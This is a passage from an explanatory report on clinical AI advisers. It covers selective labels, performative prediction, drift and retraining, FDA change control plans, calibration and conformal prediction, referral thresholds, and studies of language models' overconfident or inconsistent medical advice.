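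Reweighting needs no extra tests, but it needs a record of why doctors tested some patients and not others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients still had a fever on the third day, and all the resistant infections were among them. Doctors cultured 120 of these 200 and found 60 resistant, which is half. They cultured 30 of the other 800 and found none. Scaling each result up to its group gives 100 resistant infections among the 200 and none among the 800, so the estimate returns to 10%. But each of those 30 cultures now represents about 27 patients, so a single resistant result among them would have raised the estimate to 12.7%.

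The weights will also be wrong if doctors chose whom to test based on something not in the record, such as how ill the patient looked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem for decision-makers such as judges, who may see more than the algorithm does. Its exact estimates require that selection was unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. Without the first condition, it gives only a range for some measures of error. In the antibiotic example, a hospital that assumed nothing about the 850 untested patients could conclude only that between 6% and 91% of infections resist B.

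Two other repairs use the experts' behaviour. Some doctors test far more than others, and if patients see whoever is on duty, test results from the keen tester's patients show what the other doctors missed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out what can be learned this way. The method fails if the keen tester also gets the sickest patients. The second repair applies when experts almost always make the same decision about a kind of case, so the model can treat their decision as the correct answer. In the simulations of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), this did better than the alternatives except in its known failure mode. If all the experts share a bias, they will look consistent, and the model will copy them.

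### Advice that changes its own training data

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if the advice helped produce them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea back almost a century, to work on economic forecasts that change the economy.

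*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a clinical example. A model warns that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure remains stable. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, the model appears to have overestimated the risk, because staff acted on its warnings and prevented the drops in blood pressure it had predicted.

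The effect of retraining depends on how strongly staff respond to the predictions. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would develop low blood pressure if nobody intervened, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough treatment to lower the actual risk by half a point. The first model, fitted to old records, predicts 40%. Staff act on it, and only 20% develop the problem. The retrained model predicts 20%, so staff treat less and the actual figure rises to 30%. Because of the update, 10 more patients in every 100 develop the problem. The next model predicts 30%, and the actual figure is 25%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual figures both settle at about 27%.

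In this example, each new prediction equals 40 − *k* × the old one, where *k* is the strength of the response. If *k* is below 1, the prediction settles at 40 ÷ (1 + *k*) with repeated retraining. If *k* equals 1, the prediction alternates between 40% and 0%. When the model predicts 40%, staff prevent every case, so the next model predicts 0%. Nobody then gets treatment, and the prediction returns to 40%.

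Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives the same model again. They prove conditions under which retraining reaches such a model. But according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractically hard to compute. The paper also proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously reaches a form of stability however people respond to the predictions.

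But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In the example, the stable model predicts a 27% risk of low blood pressure, and 27% of patients develop it, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. That 27% is the risk for patients whom staff are already treating in response to the model. The risk without treatment is still 40%, so a new doctor who reads the prediction as the risk of doing nothing will badly underestimate that risk.

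A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose half of a certain group of patients survive with intensive treatment and 10% without it, and a model fitted when few of them received it predicts 20% survival. Doctors who trust the model stop offering the treatment, and survival falls to 10%. Despite this harm, the model may now separate survivors from non-survivors better than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) identifies mathematically which models can do this. It also proves that a model well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because it can't have changed the outcomes. The paper notes that a fall in a model's ability to rank patients may be a sign that the model is helping.

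These results apply most directly when the model predicts something that treatment is supposed to change. The antibiotic adviser predicts whether a bacterium resists B, and prescribing C instead doesn't change whether that patient's bacterium resists B. Feedback can still occur more slowly, because if the adviser recommends B for most patients, resistance to B may spread over the following years. Makers can therefore avoid part of the problem by having the model predict something that the current patient's treatment won't change.

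This problem has arisen in Scotland, where a score called SPARRA predicts which people will need emergency admission to hospital. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how the fourth version was developed when GPs could already see scores from the third and might act on them. If a risk factor prompts GPs to intervene effectively, it can look harmless in the next version's training data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on such data may remove useful signals from it, and calls for better methods of handling these updates.

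### Why a locked system also gets worse

Leaving a system alone is still unsafe because of *drift*, a change in the cases or in how the facts relate to the outcome. A hospital may begin to treat older patients, doctors may change what they prescribe first, or the laboratory may buy a machine that reads potassium slightly higher. A locked model does not adjust to such changes. Written procedures also go out of date, as MYCIN's did within five years.

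*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* measured how a model's performance declined over time. The model uses facts recorded when a patient arrives at an emergency department to predict whether the patient will be admitted. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on records from 2018 to 2023 with no retraining, retraining every six months and retraining every quarter. AUROC in the table is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who went home.

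| Policy, 2018–2023 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.875 | 83.0% |
| Every half-year | 0.893 | 85.9% |
| Every quarter | 0.892 | 85.7% |

Retraining helped a little, and doing it twice as often didn't help more. The locked model's AUROC was higher in these six years than the 0.860 it had on its training data. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well by how likely they were to need a bed, while its estimate of how many would need one had become much less accurate. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the covid pandemic, so a calmer period might show less.

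The simulation tested retraining under best-case conditions. It ran on past records, so its predictions could not affect patients and create a feedback loop. Hospitals also record almost every patient's admission or discharge, which minimizes the problem of selective labels. An adviser that changes what doctors do, in a setting where outcomes are often missing, would probably gain less from retraining.

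Retraining is also slow to reflect sudden changes. If a regulator announces that drug B is dangerous for patients with heart disease, someone can add a rule the same day. A learned model has no cases from after the announcement to train on, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that such a model may reinforce the outdated practice. This is a good reason to use hybrid systems, in which people can change the prohibitions by hand while the model learns gradual changes in resistance.

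The hardest practical question is whether a change is drift. If a model predicts a 40% risk and only 25% of patients have the outcome, the patients may have become healthier, and retraining is the right response. But the same figures would appear if the warnings were helping doctors prevent the outcome, and retraining would then weaken those warnings. A hospital can distinguish the two by hiding the score for a random group of patients and seeing how they fare, but if the score is useful, some of those patients will be worse off. Recording which treatment followed each warning carries less risk but gives weaker evidence, since doctors treat the sickest patients most.

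### How makers can control updates

Every release needs a version number that covers everything that can change the advice, including the rules, the limits, the model and the software that prepares its data. SPARRA's developers built the fourth version in a secure environment and could not export the trained model, because it might have leaked patient information. Engineers rebuilt the data preparation elsewhere, retrained the model with different software versions and a different split of the data, and checked that its performance matched the original's. The model in use was close to the one the developers had evaluated, but not identical. If the software stores the version number with each recommendation, the hospital can work out which outcomes followed which version.

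A fixed test set, which the maker never uses for training, shows whether a new version is better than the old one on the same cases. The total score isn't enough. If both versions get 960 of 1,000 cases right, the new one may have fixed 20 mistakes and introduced 20 others, and some of the new ones may be prescriptions that could kill. The maker has to look at the cases that changed. A fixed set also ages along with everything else, so the maker needs a second set of recent cases, preferably with randomly chosen cultures. (Monitoring after release belongs to the wider test programme, which a later section covers.)

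*Rollback* means restoring the previous version when a new one proves worse. It works only if the maker has kept the whole earlier system, and it can't remove the bad version's influence from the records that will train the next one. A continuously adapting system can be rolled back only if its maker saves copies of it. The maker could save a copy each night and test it before it goes live the next day, but that would amount to very frequent periodic retraining.

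In the United States, the maker of a medical device must usually apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 created an exception for makers with a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, is the current guidance on such plans for AI devices and replaced the text of December 2024. Both versions describe a plan with three parts, which the adviser's maker might fill in like this:

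- **Description of modifications:** refit the resistance model every six months to cultures from the hospital that uses it.
- **Modification protocol:** use a random sample of cultures, run both test sets, and release the new model only if it meets limits fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** list the benefits and risks, including the risk that selective cultures inflate the estimates, and explain how the protocol deals with them.

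Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make these changes without asking again. The 2024 text gives examples of suitable changes: retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a subgroup of the original patients. A plan can't change the device's intended use. The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates, and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. It also wants makers to tell users that the device may change. A maker that departs from its plan will probably need a new application, and selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or an injunction. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 text also sets out when a change needs a new submission.

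The plan's protection depends on its protocol, because the FDA does not intend to re-review changes that a maker has carried out as planned. If the adviser's plan had tested new models on whatever cultures doctors took, a model that had learned a resistance rate of 40% would have matched those cultures very well and passed. Regulators elsewhere are moving in the same direction as the FDA. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued its own guidance for software to harmonise the rules.

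### When the supplier changes the language model

A change control plan assumes that the maker decides when the system changes, but a maker that builds on another company's language model may not. Suppose the antibiotic adviser uses such a model to find allergies in doctors' notes, and the supplier replaces it with a version that does better on general tests. The old version recorded "came out in a rash after A as a child" as an allergy. The new one leaves it out as too vague. The adviser's rules and resistance model have not changed, but it now recommends A to some patients who may be allergic to it.

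In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA asks how makers should handle changes that begin with the supplier. Comments are open until 19 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper suggests that makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. Innolitics reports that the paper discusses retesting a changed device on the capabilities tested before its release, possibly under a change control plan.

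The device maker and the FDA may both know little about how the supplier's model works, MedTech Dive reports. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which suppliers would confidentially describe their models and commit to giving notice of updates. Device makers could refer to this file in their applications. But the FDA acknowledges in its paper that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

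Innolitics advises makers to negotiate with the supplier for notice of changes and the right to keep using a fixed version. A fixed version gives the maker time to test the next one, but only while the supplier keeps the old one running. In 2024, Innolitics proposed that makers without such a contract rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This test would probably catch the missing allergies if its cases included vague descriptions of old reactions. But if the supplier switched models in the morning, the adviser would use the new one on a full day's patients before the test ran.

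## How can one tell that advice is overconfident, and what can be done about it?

A supplier's new language model might recommend the same drugs as the old one, but with 95% confidence instead of 80%. A nightly test that scored only the recommendations would miss the change. To find out whether 95% is justified, the hospital needs a record of past advice, the confidence stated with it, and the reference standard's later answer.

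### What calibration means

A system is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives confidence *p*, a share *p* turn out right. In symbols,

P(advice is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

for every value of *p* that the system uses. If the share is lower than *p*, the system is overconfident at that level. A single mistake proves nothing, because 1 in 20 recommendations made at 95% should be wrong.

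Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, while accuracy is the overall share of its advice that is right. A system that is right 90% of the time but always states 99% confidence is overconfident, but most doctors would prefer it to a calibrated system that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%.

Calibration also differs from the ability to rank cases. Suppose 10% of infections at a hospital resist drug B. A model that gives every patient a 10% chance of resistance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between patients. A model that gives 52% to every resistant infection and 51% to all the rest ranks them perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong. The hospital admission model in the previous section became more like the second model during the pandemic.

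### Measuring the gap

Suppose a hospital follows up 1,000 recommendations from an adviser that uses three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 312 | 78% | 17 points too high |
| 80% | 300 | 222 | 74% | 6 points too high |
| 60% | 300 | 204 | 68% | 8 points too low |

A *reliability diagram* plots such a table, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share right up the side. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Here the 95% point lies far below it and the 60% point lies above it. The points still rise from left to right, so higher confidence goes with better advice, but accuracy rises much less than stated confidence. Each point also has a margin of error, which for the 78% is about 4 percentage points with 400 recommendations. With only 20, it would be about 18 percentage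 points, and the hospital could hardly rule out that the stated 95% was correct.

*Expected calibration error* is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of recommendations in each group. In the table it is 0.4 × 17 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 11 points. Most systems produce figures such as 83.2%, so an evaluator has to sort them into groups, or bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. If the hospital put all 1,000 recommendations into one bin, the average confidence would be 80% and the share right 73.8%. The error would fall to 6.2 points, because underconfidence at the bottom would cancel some of the overconfidence at the top. Very narrow bins can inflate the error, because each contains few cases. In a sample of ten cases from a perfectly calibrated 80% group, the share right will typically differ from 80% by about 10 points by chance. A calibration error is hard to interpret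 without the bins and the number of cases in each.

The *calibration slope* and *intercept* avoid bins by fitting a curve to the individual cases. If *q* is the actual chance that the advice is right, the curve is

ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

A calibrated system has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated figures are too extreme. The adviser in the table has a slope of about 0.2 and an intercept of about 0.7. (Medical researchers often report a different intercept, calculated with the slope fixed at 1, which shows whether the figures are too high or too low on average.) The slope and intercept can't describe every pattern. For example, a system that was overconfident only between 90% and 95% might still have a slope close to 1.

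The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. The 95% group scores

0.78 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.22 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.2005.

If the system had honestly stated 78%, the group would have scored

0.78 × (1 − 0.78)² + 0.22 × (0 − 0.78)² = 0.1716.

The difference is 0.0289, the square of the 0.17 gap. In general, a group with stated confidence *p* and true share *q* scores (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term penalizes misstated confidence, so a system can't improve its expected score by exaggerating.

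The second term depends on how well the system separates good advice from bad. Suppose three-quarters of the 95% group are routine infections, for which the advice is right 94% of the time, and the rest are complicated ones, for which it is right only 30% of the time. Overall, the advice is right 78% of the time. A system that could distinguish the two kinds, and stated 94% and 30%, would have a Brier score of 0.0948. But a Brier score alone doesn't show which term made it bad. A well-calibrated system can score worse than an overconfident one if its cases are harder.

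### Repairing the numbers

A developer can often correct overconfidence without changing the model. The developer compares the model's stated probabilities with the actual outcomes in past cases that were not used to fit the model, then adjusts future probabilities accordingly. The three common methods make different assumptions about how the stated probabilities relate to the outcomes.

*Platt scaling* fits the curve with a slope and an intercept, then displays *q* instead of *p*. It estimates only two numbers, so it needs relatively few cases, but it works poorly if the true relation has a different shape.

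*Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer to an even split between the options. The method never changes which option ranks first, and it suits models that choose among many options. It relies on one correction fitting all levels of confidence.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that advice with higher confidence is at least as likely to be right. It fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises. If the 80% group in the table had been right 80% of the time, more often than the 95% group, the method would have merged the two and assigned both a confidence of 79%. This flexibility requires more data, because with few cases the steps follow chance variation.

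| Stated | Actually right | After Platt scaling | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 78% | 78% | 81% | 78% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% | 67% | 74% |
| 60% | 68% | 69% | 55% | 68% |

The best temperature for these cases is about 2. It brings the top group close to the truth but makes the other two groups worse, since one of them was already underconfident. Isotonic regression looks perfect partly because it was tested on the same cases it was fitted to, and a fair comparison would use new ones.

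No repair improves the advice itself. Of the 400 recommendations in the top group, 88 are wrong both before and after it.

The repairs also depend on future patients resembling past ones. Suppose another hospital buys the repaired system, and half of its patients in the top group, instead of a quarter, have complicated infections. The advice will be right for 62% of that group, but the screen will still show 78%. The new hospital could refit the repair to its own cases, but it would have to choose them carefully. If its laboratory results come mostly from patients who aren't getting better, the repair will make the system underconfident.

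### A list of options with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a list that contains the right answer at a frequency chosen in advance. For example, if a learned model estimates which bacterium is causing an infection, a hospital could choose to have the list include the true one 90% of the time.

1. The maker takes 99 past infections that the laboratory has identified and that played no part in fitting the model.
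2. For each infection, it subtracts the model's probability for the true bacterium from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every bacterium with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the model assigns probabilities of 70% to *E. coli*, 20% to *Klebsiella* and 6% to *Pseudomonas*, the list contains the first two. With *n* past cases and an accepted error rate of *α*, the cut-off is the score whose position is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number.

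If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 past ones, the score for the new patient's true bacterium is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces longer lists.

However, the 90% is an average over all patients. The lists might include the true bacterium for 97% of routine infections and only 69% of complicated ones, which averages to 90% if a quarter of infections are complicated. At the hospital where half are complicated, the same lists would include the true bacterium 83% of the time.

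The guarantee also applies only to all the lists together, and may not hold for a subset of them. A designer who lets the system make a recommendation only when its list has a single entry therefore can't assume that 90% of those recommendations will be right. Out of 1,000 lists, 400 might have one entry and 80 of those might be wrong, while only 20 of the 600 longer lists leave out the true bacterium. The 100 failures match the 10% that the guarantee allows, but 20% of the system's recommendations are wrong.

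### When the system should refer the case

If a system can withhold advice, its designers need a rule for when it should. Suppose wrong advice costs 10, a referral to a specialist costs 1, and right advice costs nothing. Advice with a chance *p* of being right has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*). This is less than 1 only if *p* is above 90%, so the system should advise above 90% and refer the case otherwise. In general, the threshold is

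1 − (cost of a referral ÷ cost of an error).

The rule works only if the adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. At a stated confidence of 95%, the adviser calculates an expected cost of 0.5 per patient, which is less than the referral cost of 1, so it gives advice instead of referring the patient. But its advice is right only 78% of the time, so the true expected cost is 10 × 0.22 = 2.2 per patient. For the 400 patients in the top group, the expected cost is 880, compared with 400 if they were all referred.

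After a repair, the system would show 78% and refer all 400 cases. This would save 480, but the system would no longer give any advice, because no group in the table reaches 90%. A model that could separate routine infections from complicated ones would bring a larger benefit. It would advise on the 300 routine cases at an expected cost of 0.6 each and refer the other 100, for a total of 280.

The costs are the hardest part to get right. Specialists make mistakes too, and if 5% of referrals lead to an error, the cost of a referral rises from 1 to 1.5 and the threshold falls to 85%. Errors also differ in seriousness. Giving drug A to a patient with a severe allergy might cost 1,000 on the same scale, which would raise the threshold for A to 99.9%. Few hospitals have enough cases to check whether a stated confidence of 99.9% is correct, which is one reason to handle such dangers with a written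 prohibition instead.

In the summer of 2024, Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in Los Angeles, used an AI system that made recommendations only when its confidence was above a high threshold. The Jerusalem Post's *AI may be better than physicians at making clinical decision* describes a study of 461 visits there. The system withheld recommendations in about 20% of cases. Four experienced physicians rated its recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits, compared with 67% for the treating physicians' decisions. They judged 2.8% of the system's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions.

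The 77% means little without the 20%, because a maker can usually improve its system's advice by raising the threshold so that the system advises on fewer patients. The study also covered only common complaints. Tel Aviv University's *Can AI Help Doctors Make Better Diagnoses?* reports that these made up about two-thirds of the clinic's cases. If the system withheld advice in 20% of those, it would have advised on a little over half of the clinic's patients. The researchers didn't know which physicians had looked at the recommendations, so the study doesn't show whether the advice improved anyone's care.

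### Confidence carried by words

A maker can get a confidence figure from a language model by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to the next piece of text, by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears, or by asking the model for a number between 0 and 100. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, summarise earlier research on the last method. On questions with checkable answers, the stated number can predict whether the answer is right, and may be better calibrated than the text probabilities. But models are often overconfident, and the quality of their figures varies with the model, the task and how the question is asked.

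Most written advice doesn't express its confidence as a number, so readers have to judge it from the wording. "Repeat the colonoscopy after three years" sounds more certain than "consider repeating it". Guideline panels use such differences deliberately. They make a strong recommendation when almost every patient should follow it, and a weak one when the evidence is thin or the choice depends on what the patient wants.

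Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested whether a language model gives guideline advice with the same certainty as the guideline itself. They wrote a short case for each of 59 statements from four European guidelines on colorectal disease. In December 2025 they put the cases to GPT-5 (version 5.2) and asked for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists then judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

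| Guideline statements | Content agreed | Wording matched |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| 44 strong recommendations | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| 15 weak recommendations | 93.3% | 33.3% |

The model's content was just as good for weak recommendations as for strong ones, but it worded two-thirds of the weak ones too firmly. A test that scored only the content would have missed the problem. (The paper's counts of matched answers for strong and weak recommendations add up to 43, while its overall count is 44, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

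The researchers then asked the same questions with an added instruction to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word the answer to match. The share of answers with matching wording rose to 94.9%, which is encouraging because a maker could build the instruction into its product. But the instruction closely followed the criterion that the specialists were scoring, the researchers collected only one answer to each question, and the specialists knew how strong each recommendation was. The result also concerns faithfulness to the guideline, which differs from calibration as the table above uses the term, because an answer can reproduce a guideline's caution perfectly even if the guideline is wrong.

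Wording can also be too cautious. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, compared models' answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force. The answers that differed mostly did so by avoiding a definite statement, and newer models did better. Johnson reports that the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 agreed with the Task Force about 95% of the time when prompted to reason step by step. An instruction to hedge more would therefore improve some recommendations and harm others. Advice should be as confident as the evidence supports, so telling a doctor that a well-proven screening test "may be worth discussing" is also bad advice.

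The number of options in an answer also conveys confidence. If a system names only one diagnosis, the doctor may assume that it has ruled out the others. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 language models on clinical cases. The models were increasingly accurate when they had full information, but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes the same pattern in tests on 29 cases, where models had trouble producing a broad enough list and keeping the alternatives open. A doctor most needs the alternatives when information is lacking, because the doctor hasn't yet ordered the tests that could separate them.

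A long list of suggestions can be uninformative too. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models' advice on mental health, extracted 494,328 interventions from 35,055 answers, or about 14 per answer. The models recommended 85.3% of them outright, advised against 8.8%, and did both in the same answer for another 1.6%. A clinician who receives 14 suggestions, most of them positive, still has to work out which have good evidence.

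### When guidelines conflict

Advice can also seem too certain because it follows one guideline and omits a conflicting one. A 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, led by Dean Ariel of the Israeli health organisation Clalit and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University, shows how much this can matter. For each of 15 recommendations by Choosing Wisely, a campaign against low-value medical care, the researchers wrote ten scenarios in which the patient didn't need the test or treatment and five similar ones in which the patient did. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may well need one.

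According to Tuổi Trẻ's *AI y tế ‘thà chữa thừa còn hơn bỏ sót’*, six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered each of the 225 scenarios three times, for a total of 4,050 answers. The models recommended care in 5.4% of the answers where the patient didn't need it, and advised against care in 0.6% of the answers where the patient did.

Two topics accounted for 128 of the roughly 146 unnecessary recommendations in the study. UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses* reports unnecessary recommendations in 28.3% of answers about electrocardiograms for low-risk patients and 42.8% of answers about ultrasound scans of small thyroid nodules found by chance. Each topic had 180 answers (ten scenarios, six models, three runs), so these rates correspond to 51 electrocardiograms and 77 ultrasounds. On the other 13 topics, the rate was below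 1%.

The researchers linked the thyroid result to a disagreement between the American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology over whether small nodules need imaging. The 42.8% therefore partly measures how often the models departed from the standard the study chose. Laban told The Jewish Chronicle that the rate of unnecessary testing on identical cases ranged from below 10% to 80% across models (*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*).

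A doctor who consults one model doesn't see how sharply the models disagree. Asking again wouldn't reveal it either, because the models rarely changed their recommendation between runs, as Ariel explained in ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*. Where the maker knows that two guidelines conflict, the obvious remedy would be to show both. Comparing several models might help to find conflicts the maker doesn't know about.

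The scenarios were standardised, each was a single question in English, and another AI system graded the answers before physicians reviewed them. The low error rates may not carry over to open-ended work. In a study in *NEJM AI*, 20 language models read 200 notes from outpatient and emergency visits and wrote a care plan for each. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* reports that the models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. When the physician had ordered no diagnostic tests, the models added tests 45% to 79% of the time.

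The two studies used different standards, which probably explains part of the contrast. The *Annals* researchers wrote their own scenarios, so they knew which ones called for care. The *NEJM AI* researchers compared the models' plans with what physicians had ordered, and physicians sometimes omit things they should order. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included something the physician had missed.

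### When nobody can establish the right answer

All the measures of calibration require someone to mark the advice as right or wrong, which no one can do for some questions, such as those that depend on whether the patient values a longer life or fewer side effects. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models statements of patients' values and found that the models started with different leanings and shifted only modestly in response. A doctor can't check these initial leanings against a fact, as one can check an estimate of resistance against a laboratory result, but can reasonably want to know that a model leaned one way before it was told the patient's values.

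Vardi and Sedoc define *epistemic warrant* as the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. They estimate it by varying a question, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and checking whether the model's choice changes.

| Test | Example | Category if the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask it ten more times | No Warrant |
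| Reword it without changing the decision | Swap the order, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| Narrow it | Ask about engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| Broaden or shift it | Ask about high-school students | Basic Warrant |

The recommendation gets the category of the first test it fails, or Strong Warrant if it passes them all. A change in a narrower case isn't necessarily a fault. If an adviser prefers drug B for adults in general but switches to C for those with failing kidneys, the doctor learns that the kidneys are worth checking before accepting B.

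Vardi and Sedoc applied the tests to seven models, using 100 everyday and professional questions. The most capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, received No Warrant on 81. Every model would normally answer these questions fluently, so someone reading a single reply could not tell that reordering the options would have reversed it.

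The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their advice was warranted. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100% confidence but changed their answers when the question was repeated and when it was reworded. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 95% confidence and changed its answer when the question was reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated only 45% confidence in its choice of whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but that choice survived every test. Across the 100 questions, confidence and warrant tended to rise together, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.64 depending on the model.

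Vardi and Sedoc had no right answers to compare against, so they had to check the method indirectly. They asked 63 members of the public to answer the same questions, about 21 for each. People agreed more on the questions where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant, and this relation was clear for six of the seven models. But popular agreement is weak evidence that advice is sound, especially on technical matters. A more relevant check used 40 questions, on subjects such as hiring and sourcing, that specialists had written or reviewed and sorted into the four categories in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the specialists' category for 60% of the questions and GPT-4.1 nano's for 30%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

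The test results also depend on how many variations the tester tries. A model that chooses B 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of switching at least once in ten repeats, and a single switch is enough for No Warrant. A model can also receive Strong Warrant merely because nobody thought of the variation that would have changed its answer. Specialists in the field could supply better variations than the general-purpose language model that generated most of them in this study.

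A more serious weakness is that a model that never changes its answer passes every test, even when that answer is wrong. If its training data contained an outdated treatment guideline, it might recommend the old treatment however the question is put, and receive Strong Warrant for advice that could hurt the patient. Vardi and Sedoc suggest first trying each model on varied questions to identify models that give uniformly high or low results.

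They also caution that the category alone can't determine whether to act, since a decision with minor, reversible consequences needs less support than one with serious, permanent consequences. The deferral rule weighs those consequences, but it requires a probability that the advice is right, which Strong Warrant doesn't supply. A hospital that wanted to use warrant to decide which cases to refer would have to set the cut-off by judgement.

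## Can one system advise experts in many fields?

A cut-off that suits a hospital may be wrong for a law firm, even if both use the same software. A company that sells one advisory system to doctors, lawyers and engineers can reuse most of the program, but it has to replace or recheck every number and rule that came from a single field.

### What carries over

The maker of the antibiotic adviser might sell a version to engineers who decide whether a cracked aircraft part can stay in service. The engineers could use the same screens, system for logging advice, and language model for reading written notes. They could also use the same code for Platt scaling, which needs only a list of stated probabilities and outcomes. But they couldn't use the correction that this code produced for the hospital, because nobody would know how often the advice on cracked parts was right until someone had followed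 up enough parts.

The base rate also changes from field to field. The hospital alarm was right about 16% of the time. If it were used to inspect parts, and 1 part in 1,000 had a dangerous crack, it would be right only about once in 112 alarms.

The maker also has to reset the limit for referring a case. The hospital's 90% limit was set on the assumption that wrong advice is ten times as bad as a referral. If wrong advice is only twice as bad, the limit falls to 50%.

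Many rules are local too. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the reliability of a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings, among other things. For example, a statement about how much notice a landlord must give can be correct in one state and wrong in another.

Fields also differ in how anyone finds out whether the advice was right, and how soon.

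| Task | Reference standard | Usual delay | Cost of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Rain gauge | A day | Usually small, but large in a flood |
| Choosing an antibiotic | Laboratory culture, if someone takes one | A day or two | Failed treatment, sometimes death |
| Choosing a cancer treatment | Survival and side effects | Months to years | Lost time or needless side effects |
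| Legal research | The law in force in that court, which lawyers may dispute | Minutes to check a citation, months or years for a ruling | A lost case |
| Setting bail | Re-arrest or a missed hearing, known only for people released | Months | Needless detention, or a new crime |
| Passing a cracked part | Closer inspection, or failure in use | Days to years | Needless repair, or an accident |

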